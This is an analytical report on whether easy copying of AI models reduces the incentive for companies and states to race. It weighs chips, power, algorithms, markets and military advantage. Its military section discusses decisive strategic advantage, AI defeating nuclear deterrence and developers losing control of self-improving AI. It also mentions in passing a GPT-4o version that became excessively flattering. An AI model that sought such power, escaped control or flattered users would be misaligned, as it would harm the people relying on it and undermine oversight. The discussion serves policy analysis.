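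Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Epoch estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied that year, it would reach only about 11 percent. At that point its processors would limit output, because Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC.

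H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but the speed of a chip running a model often depends more on how fast its memory delivers the weights. Huawei's best chip of 2026 delivers 4 terabytes a second, and Nvidia's B300 delivers 8. The Huawei chip probably costs about half as much, so it provides the same bandwidth per dollar. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's total output for 2026 would be at most 7 or 8 percent of Nvidia's. So China is probably less far behind in running copies than in training models, though Epoch adds that Nvidia's better software widens the gap in practice.

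Even if an AI model is non-rival, it needs memory to run, and memory is scarce outside China too. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, the market research firm IDC said that supply agreements and firm AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. The scarcity has made phones more expensive. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent.

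Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Most of the newer chips went to the United States, so its lead in AI workers may be growing faster than one would expect from its share of computing power.

### Electricity and building time

American companies have most of the chips but may struggle to power them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. OpenAI's power use grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need about 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United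 States added in 2024. Better chips ease the problem somewhat, since OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 while its electricity use grew less than tenfold.

China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. More than 80 percent was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated capacity. But China's AI chips probably need only two or three gigawatts, so electricity is not what limits Chinese AI. If Huawei can make enough chips, cheap power also partly makes up for their weakness, because companies can afford to run more of them.

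A rival with spare chips can start using a stolen model within days, but getting more chips and power takes years. In the United States, the typical power project that began operating in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Data centres can be built quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) said it had built its first one in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an old factory and on-site gas turbines. Chip plants take much longer. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

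An actor that plans to wait and copy a model still has to order the chips and power to run it before the model exists.

### Better algorithms

The best reason to doubt that hardware will decide the outcome is that the amount of computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips makes up for the difference in

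ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years,

or a little over 15 months. If its stock of chips also grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as worldwide sales of AI computing power have been growing, it needs only 10 months.

Ho and colleagues' figure covers training, but running costs matter more for the number of copies, and they have fallen even faster. Epoch finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, partly because chips have improved too. At those rates, a tenfold disadvantage disappears in about 4 to 13 months.

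What disappears is the follower's shortfall against what the leader had at the start. The leader can use the better algorithms as well. Suppose both sides have the same model, neither buys any more chips, and the computing each worker needs falls sixfold a year:

| Months since both got the model | Leader's workers | Follower's workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 1 million |
| 6 | 24 million | 2.4 million |
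| 15 | 94 million | 9.4 million |
| 24 | 360 million | 36 million |

After 15 months the follower has nearly as many workers as the leader began with, but the leader still has ten times as many as the follower. At the frontier, the leader would probably spend some of its computing power on a more capable model instead of on more workers, and the follower would then have to copy that model and find chips to run it.

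How much the remaining gap matters depends on the job. Once a health service has enough AI workers to read its scans, it loses nothing if another country has ten times as many. But if two sides are searching for flaws in the same software, one to attack and the other to defend, the side with ten times as many workers will probably find most of the flaws first. AI research may be more like the search for flaws, because the aim is to get ahead of the other side.

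Training also takes less hardware than people often assume. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 100,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about a month. China has roughly twenty times as many H100-equivalents, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop a Chinese company from training a comparable model if it knew how.

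The companies' rankings support Kaplan. Epoch estimates that Anthropic was third in computing power at the end of 2025, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch's capabilities index in November 2026. Evidently a company can overcome having a third less hardware, but 80 or 90 percent less would be harder to overcome because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

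### Buying chips without being first

In the worked example from economic theory, racing for a model that rivals can copy within months is worthwhile only if the winner keeps a lasting edge. Better data centres could provide that edge, but only if the country gets them by finishing first. A country that already has nine times its rival's chips can finish second, copy the model, and still run nine times as many copies. Those chips are very valuable to it, but they don't increase its gain from being first.

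Access to computing power depends mostly on being able to buy or rent it, not on being first to an AI capability. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. They have it because they could pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent the rest. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, both of which compete with its own models. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China would need only a willing seller to get those chips, which is why export controls matter so much.

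Parrack draws a similar conclusion for American policy. If the United States' real advantage is its computing power and not a few months' lead in research, it probably doesn't need to develop frontier AI as quickly, as long as it keeps that advantage.

Being first helps a company buy chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic has been securing more computing capacity because demand for its models is growing fast. Customers and investors fund this spending largely because the companies' models are among the best. In Sytsma's growth model, using income to buy hardware in this way can turn an early lead into a lasting one.

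Cheap copying of software may therefore move the race to chips and power. These are rival goods, so ordering early brings a real advantage. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) already says that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead". Such a race could speed up AI almost as much as a race for the best model, because companies can use the same chips for research.

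Chips become outdated quickly, which gives buyers one reason to wait. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so a government that fills its data centres today will get far less from its electricity than later buyers will. Power stations and grid connections keep their value much better than chips do.

Physical supplies, unlike files, can also be attacked or blockaded. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States, but the United States also depends on China. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.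 A state that fears losing these supplies has a reason to build its own factories early, whichever country has the best model.

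## Markets: adoption, customers and lock-in

If customers stayed with the company that first sold them a capability, that company would keep an advantage even after rivals copied its model. Customers might stay because the product becomes more useful as more people use it (a network effect), because it is hard to leave, because the seller learns from its users, or because the seller controls the channels through which products reach them. Early sales may also pay for the next model.

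### What happened to earlier pioneers

Until the late 1980s, business schools mostly taught that entering a market first is an advantage. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988) questioned this in *First Movers Advantages*. They thought a pioneer might gain by leading in technology, by taking scarce resources first, or by winning customers who are reluctant to change. But a late entrant can wait until it is clear what customers want, enter when the technology changes, exploit the pioneer's slowness to adapt, and free-ride on the pioneer's investment, as it does when it cheaply copies the pioneer's software.

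When *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) was published, most studies had found that pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets. But those studies left out pioneers that had failed, and they let firms decide whether to call themselves pioneers. In one popular database, 52 percent did. Golder and Tellis instead used books and articles written as each market emerged to identify the first seller in 36 product categories. They compared these pioneers with "early leaders", the firms that sold the most when the market began to grow.

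| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, or 5 years in categories that began after the Second World War. For example, MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, and IBM, which entered in 1981, led the market when Golder and Tellis wrote. They attribute the early leaders' success to heavy spending on building the market. But the comparison is biased in favor of early leaders, because a firm counted as one only if it was already succeeding.

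The study also measured market share, not profit. In the postwar categories, pioneers typically led for about five years, and some that later failed may have earned a good return in that time. However, UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2003 paper by William Boulding and Markus Christen, who found that being first lowers long-run profits on average.

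Pioneers do better where technology changes slowly. European mobile operators that pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when third-generation networks arrived. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers have smaller market shares and fail more often where later entrants benefit from newer technology. AI is changing faster than any of these products did, so a pioneer's position in AI should be unusually hard to keep.

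### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two could. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of one, because a model is expensive to train and cheap to use. They also describe a kind of network effect, in which a popular model collects more data from its users, improves, and attracts more users.

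Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and they expected OpenAI's revenue for 2025 to exceed $13 billion. Followers also pay much less than leaders. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a much better model than GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so the first company would have a monopoly only until a second could afford to build.

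They also point out that performance rises slowly with computing power. Suppose making a model twice as good by some measure takes a hundred times as much computing power. A model 90 percent as good as the leader's then needs only half as much, and one 71 percent as good needs only a tenth.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the cost of a single training run, which leaves out most of what a company spends on research. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). A newcomer that wanted to lead rather than follow would need very rich backers.

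Goldstein and Salib think the leading firms may earn unusually high profits for a few months, until competition from followers eliminates those profits, and that this pushes the leaders to innovate again. They therefore don't conclude that easy copying discourages innovation. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work they read as showing that innovation peaks when competition is moderate.

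Copying can push a leading company to release new models faster. Suppose a company earns 10 a month while its newest model is ahead and 2 a month once rivals match it. It can release a new model once or three times a year.

| Copying lag | Yearly income, one release | Yearly income, three releases | Value of each extra release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 months | 56 | 120 | 32 |
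| 1 month | 32 | 48 | 8 |
| None | 24 | 24 | 0 |

In an example with invented figures, a company gains nothing by hurrying if nobody can match it for a year, but it has a strong reason to release more often if rivals can match it in four months. The incentive shrinks again as copying becomes almost instant. The measured lags of three to ten months are in the range where copying could make a company hurry more.

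### Do customers switch?

AI assistants lack the strongest kind of network effect. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a chatbot answers just as well if none of their friends use it.

In a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82 percent used at least two AI assistants and 53 percent used at least three. ChatGPT was the most popular, with 67 percent, followed by Gemini with 48 percent. About 31 percent of the Claude users who answered the question about switching had switched from another assistant, compared with 9 percent of ChatGPT users. Most people start with ChatGPT, which is a benefit of having been early. The sample was small, and less technical users may be more likely to stay with the first assistant they try.

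Software developers switch even more easily. Many of them use OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many companies. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that developers there adopted new models within weeks and often used several in the same app. But some new models drew customers from rivals while others mostly attracted new users, so the models were not interchangeable. Fradkin concludes that sellers may keep some power over prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that users tend to stay with a model if it is the first to fit their needs well. That gives companies some reason to be first with each new ability.

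Open-weight models have taken much of OpenRouter's traffic from closed models. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80 percent of its tokens, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories processed 23 percent, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two figures cover slightly different groups of models, and the American laboratories' traffic was still growing in absolute terms.

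The leaders' share of tokens also understates their share of spending. If prices had stayed at their 2025 averages and all other traffic had gone to open models, the four laboratories' 23 percent of tokens would still have brought in about 71 percent of spending. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so a bank that has built its systems around one model will probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers do.

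Some users stay with old models even where models are free. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 still received more requests than their successor, V3.2. A developer earns little from this loyalty if another company runs the model.

### Prices and the changing leader

OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model when the model went on sale in 2025. That August, the company charged $1.25 for GPT-5, which was more capable. Cheaper computing explains some of the fall, but a company without close rivals would have had less reason to pass the savings on.

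The company with the best model also keeps changing. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, nine points above its predecessor, when only selected users had access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second a week later. The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which came third overall but did about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task.

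Cheaper models take business from more capable ones. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent.

Suppose Opus costs $1 a task and can do everything Ergo can. A customer with 100 tasks could send them all to Ergo for $10, then send the 35 that fail to Opus for $35. The customer would complete the same 85 tasks as with Opus alone, but for $45 instead of $100, and Anthropic's sales to that customer would fall by 65 percent. This works only if the customer can tell when Ergo has failed, which is easy for code with good tests and hard for legal advice. As cheap models improve, a leader's income depends more on tasks that only its newest model can do.

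### Chinese models in American companies

In a report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees' Republican chairmen regard the trend as a threat.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Chinese model from Moonshot. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

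The chairmen fear lock-in. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later provided $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen say Chinese developers are losing money to gain users, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

DoorDash's evidence suggests a milder problem. The company told the committees that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, might take six months to replace. A company can also keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for later versions. Alibaba would therefore find it hard to charge Airbnb much, even if Airbnb has come to rely on its free model.

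The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The programme would reduce dependence on China, but it would also give American customers another cheap alternative to the leading American laboratories.

### Data and distribution

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) gives reasons to expect more lasting market power. Established companies control much of the data that AI needs, and the phones, office software and online platforms through which people use it. If those companies also sell AI, they can make it hard for a better product to reach customers. A supplier with enough market power could charge business customers both for access and for each use, and so take most of the value that AI creates for them.

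Goldstein and Salib think user data matters little now. Companies increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This requires well-designed problems and ways to check the answers, not more conversations. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

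But users can also check a model's output. In September 2025 Anysphere described retraining Cursor's autocomplete model using data on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 percent more often. Anysphere could do this because it had many customers, not because it was first to build a leading language model.

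A company can control distribution without being first with a model. Apple added ChatGPT to its iPhones in 2024, then chose Google's Gemini in January 2026 as the basis for a new version of Siri. OpenAI's early lead did not secure it that role, because Apple controlled the phones and could choose another supplier. Like the factories and sales networks in Teece's work on innovation, control of distribution lets a company profit from a model it has copied or bought.

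A company has more reason to hurry if it has no existing products through which to distribute its AI. OpenAI had no phones or office software, yet ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. It probably could not have attracted so many without an early product that people wanted. Google had less to gain from being first because it could put a later model in front of billions of people.

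### Revenue and the next model

OpenAI's early success did not keep its revenue growing. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its target. That figure had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters. The Journal's sources largely blamed a disappointing reception for GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so its reception can't explain the whole pause.

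Anthropic started selling AI later than OpenAI but has overtaken it among business customers. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $44 billion in May 2026. Graylin, a technology executive and investor, attributes much of this growth to a rush to try AI agents and sees little customer loyalty behind it. That is still a lot of money for a company to earn before its rivals catch up.

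Investors reward that kind of growth. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, enough for two more data centres like its $35 billion one in Indiana. At about the same time, OpenAI was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Copying a model doesn't give a follower access to that capital, so such access may be the most durable commercial benefit of being ahead. But it lasts only while investors expect the company to stay ahead, which gives its managers a reason to keep racing.

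### What a valuation can show

The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Investors evidently expect large profits, but the price does not show how long they expect those profits to last or how sure they are of them. If they want a return of 10 percent a year, the same price would suit a company that earns $150 billion a year forever, one that earns $244 billion a year for ten years and then nothing, or one with a 10 percent chance of being worth $15 trillion and a 90 percent chance of failure.

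An AI company can have a high valuation without a lasting monopoly. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 where four AI companies each have annual revenue of $10 trillion. Competition has cut their profit margins to 1 percent, about the same as a grocery store's, but each still makes $100 billion a year in profit.

The price was also unstable. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week, and by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it, according to Fortune. The company's implied value so rose from under $1.5 trillion to almost $2.2 trillion in about two weeks. Nobody can have learned enough in that time about how easily rivals would copy its models to explain the change.

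Investors can also be right about a technology and wrong about who will profit from it. Graylin gives the example of Cisco, which made internet equipment and was the world's most valuable company in March 2000, worth about $555 billion. The internet then grew much as optimists had expected, but Cisco's shares lost more than 85 percent of their value and did not regain their peak until December 2025.

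The incentive to race depends on how much less a company would be worth if it finished second, which can't be determined from its valuation alone. A company with plenty of chips, good engineers and loyal business customers might be worth almost as much six months behind the leader as it would be in the lead.

### Who makes use of AI

Countries that build the best models don't necessarily use AI the most. Microsoft estimated that 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 percent in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States came 24th, with 28 percent. The average was about 25 percent in richer countries and 14 percent in poorer ones. These estimates are based largely on data from Microsoft's own products and count anyone who used AI at all, regardless of how much they got out of it.

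European firms provide a better test of whether early access matters, because they can mostly buy the same models at the same time. Eurostat found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share was 42 percent in Denmark but 5 percent in Romania, and 55 percent among large firms but 17 percent among small ones. Early access can't explain much of these gaps. Skills, money, the mix of industries and existing computer systems are more likely causes, which fits Ding's view that a country's advantage comes from spreading a technology widely.

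Firms with similar access to AI can also get very different results. Elisa Pereira, Graylin and Erik Brynjolfsson studied 51 companies' use of AI and concluded that the organisation, never the model, explained why some took longer than others to transform their work. About 77 percent of the hardest problems involved issues such as poor data and the need to redesign work. The median productivity gain was 71 percent where staff stepped in only when the AI referred a problem to them, compared with 30 percent where they had to approve its work. The researchers chose only successful projects, so their study can't show how often a weak model causes a project to fail.

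These comparisons all involve models that anyone can buy. Early access would matter more if the leading companies kept their best models to themselves or sold them only to chosen customers. Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and their few months' head start was useful even though rival companies soon caught up.

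## Military analysis: what a short lead is worth

The most serious objection to the idea that cheap copying makes racing pointless is that military advantage is relative. Two companies can both profit from the same technology, and a program may be non-rival in that many states can use it at once, but any power it gives one hostile state over another is a loss for the other.

Suppose two countries are equally strong, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined strength. If a new AI system triples the strength of any country that has it, the first to get it has a 75 percent chance of winning. When its rival copies the system, both return to 50 percent. Both have paid to get the system, and neither is safer than before. A copied medicine, by contrast, would make both countries healthier.

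Both states may even end up less safe if the system helps an attacker more than a defender, because each will worry that the other will strike first.

A state that expects to finish second therefore gets little comfort from knowing it will soon have the same software, because it is in danger until it gets the copy, and the copy only restores the balance. But the copy also ends the leader's advantage, which weakens the case for racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says that "advantage is necessarily relative" and concludes that rivals with their own projects can keep up if AI improves military power only gradually. In the example, the leader gains only a few months of better odds by finishing first.

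### Turning a lead into something lasting

A short lead is worth much more if its holder can turn it into something lasting before the rival catches up, such as a conquest, a disarmed enemy, a treaty signed under pressure, or a lead in AI research that keeps growing.

Except in hacking, software does little on a battlefield until somebody builds weapons that use it. It's tempting to conclude that if the weapons take two years to build, a four-month lead is worthless. But the follower has to build weapons too. Let *L* be the copying lag, *T*₁ the time the leader needs to field the weapons once it has the software, and *T*₂ the time the follower needs once it has copied the software. The leader then has the weapons to itself for

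*L* + *T*₂ − *T*₁.

With a copying lag of four months and invented building times, the results are:

| Type of advantage | Leader's building time | Follower's building time | Leader's time alone with the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 0 months | 0 months | 4 months |
| Weapons, equal industries | 24 months | 24 months | 4 months |
| Weapons, follower builds faster | 24 months | 18 months | None; follower is 2 months ahead |
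| Weapons, follower builds slower | 24 months | 36 months | 16 months |

If two rival countries have equally capable industries, slow factories delay the leader's advantage but don't shorten it. But if one country has the stronger industry, that can matter more than the other's lead in research. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so the United States could invent a better way to control a drone swarm and still field such a swarm after China does.

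Long building times also give the rival warning. If it sees new factories going up, it can start building its own before it has the software, prepare defences, or attack the factories.

The time it takes to build weapons varies widely. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in 2015. Ukraine made a few thousand small drones in 2022 and more than a million in 2024. AI might shorten both kinds of project, but the follower will also build faster once it has the software.

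### The case that months could decide

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". In Bostrom's account, whether the first project gets one depends on how the speed of the takeoff compares with the gap between projects. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If the change takes decades, several projects will go through it together. A takeoff lasting months could have either result, and current copying lags are also measured in months.

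Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the outcome to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology.

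He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A shorter lead would then be worth as much as a longer one used to be, as in Kokotajlo's comparison with the Industrial Revolution. If military technology advanced at ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead over Iraq. A four-month lead would match it only at 60 to 90 times the normal speed.

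Aschenbrenner still thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves itself very rapidly, because the leader might have substantially superhuman systems while its rival had roughly human-level ones. The leader might not need to build much, since it could shut down the rival's forces by hacking or threaten the rival's leadership with a small number of drones.

The Gulf War is weaker support for this than it seems, most importantly because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition's lead was also in weapons it had already built and its troops had trained with for years, while a state with a new AI model would at first have only designs. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone did not explain the result. Iraqi troops had prepared their positions badly, and advanced weapons let the coalition exploit those mistakes far more than older weapons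 would have.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear power can deter an attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. An attacker that wants to be safe from retaliation therefore has to destroy, disable or intercept practically all of them. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear missiles, and its enemy has the same independent chance of stopping each one:

| Chance of stopping each missile | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
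|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Even an attacker that could stop 99.9 percent of the missiles would have about a one-in-four chance of being hit. This assumes that each missile survives or fails independently. If the attacker relied on one breakthrough to expose every submarine, its attacks could all succeed or, if the method didn't work as expected, all fail.

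Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could pass this test. In his account, better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, millions of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces from behind enemy lines, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, and China has roughly 400 such missiles, so a thousand interceptors for each missile would mean 400,000. If the American stock doubled every month, it would take about 13 months to reach that number, which is longer than any recent estimate of how far the leading Chinese models are behind.

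Finding the weapons may be more feasible than shooting them down. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017, before modern language models, that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that AI could help locate mobile missiles and submarines, and that fast autonomous weapons could knock out the systems that commanders use to give orders.

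Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. They note that many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems have no network connection and are hard to disrupt by hacking. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were similarly doubtful, and their 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs* described severe practical obstacles to finding every launcher, disabling command systems and intercepting any remaining missiles. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argued in a 2023 book that AI can also help the side that is hiding, by creating decoys and feeding false information to the enemy's sensors.

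Geist's argument matters most when the copying lag is short. A country that is four months behind in AI can hide its missiles using a model only four months older than the one the leader uses to look for them. The leader would have to be almost certain that its newer model had found them all, and could hardly test this without starting a war. A lead of a few months therefore seems unlikely to let the leader defeat a large nuclear arsenal unless AI is improving extremely fast. Small arsenals are more vulnerable because the leader has fewer weapons to disable.

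A short lead can be dangerous even if it is useless for this purpose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression that a rival can find a country's missiles could undermine deterrence. A government that believed its missiles could be found might keep them ready to launch at the first sign of attack, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

### What would the winner do?

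Supporters of racing seldom explain how a temporary lead would become permanent. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks them to suppose that the United States builds AGI a year or so before China, and to say what it would do in that year. China would now know that AGI is possible, know a good deal about how to build it, and have every reason to hurry. The United States could try to cripple Chinese AI projects by hacking, bomb them, sell China access, or simply enjoy faster economic growth until China catches up. Gwern doesn't accept "ask the AGI" as an answer, because the AGI may only suggest an option the government was already unwilling to take.

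Arbel and Tokson say a lasting victory would require the winner to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did none of these things to the Soviet Union. The coalition won the Gulf War decisively, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

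Aschenbrenner's answer is that democracies should use a healthy lead to impose safety rules on everyone else and offer the peaceful benefits of AI in return. He compares this to the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Like Bostrom, he thinks a leader that is far enough ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety.

Nuclear history doesn't fit well with the plan of using a lead to negotiate international controls. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when five countries had nuclear weapons and both superpowers wanted to stop others from getting them. Using a lead to work on safety is more realistic because it needs nobody else's consent, but it requires a long lead, and cheap copying makes leads short.

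Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single advance in AI would be decisive. In their example, a state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The follower can also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the gap gets too large. If AI improves itself fast enough to open a large gap, the developer is more likely to lose control of it, and then nobody has a decisive advantage.

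They adjust their table of payoffs accordingly. A state that races alone now gets 3 instead of 4, the same as if both sides hold back, because it may not achieve domination. If both race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters think. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers, racing still gets the same 3 as holding back if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A state that is at all unsure what its rival will do should therefore still race.

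Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state's choice affects its rival's. With these payoffs, holding back is better if it cuts the chance of the rival racing by more than a third. Suppose the rival is 90 percent likely to race against a state that races, and 50 percent likely to race against one that holds back. Racing is then worth 1.2 on average and holding back 1.5. The case against racing therefore depends at least as much on how rivals respond as on the size of the prize.

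### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions that would justify a race and try to show that the same assumptions make racing a terrible idea. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. The advantage would be decisive only if military power made a sudden leap and the new weapons could defeat nuclear deterrents.

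Under those assumptions, a state that sees its rival about to succeed has good reason to attack first. It might bomb data centres or chip factories and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If rivals can steal its work, they will keep up and the leader will gain little from racing, but if they can't, they may go to war.

A government that expects to have a stolen copy within months has less reason to risk a war. The economic models leave out this benefit of cheap copying. Perfect security for model weights would have advantages, but it would also remove this benefit.

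Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons rivals might not try to stop the leader. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they aren't racing and the leader doesn't need to race either. The leader might hide the project, though its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would be hard to conceal. Or the rivals might think they can still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

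A leading country that avoids war could still lose control of its AI, and an AI able to defeat the armies of great powers would be the worst kind to lose control of. If the country keeps control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it against their own country. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory might end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could rely on the other to do so. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is very low because they think a race would be bad even for the winner. If racing alone were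 worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50 percent.

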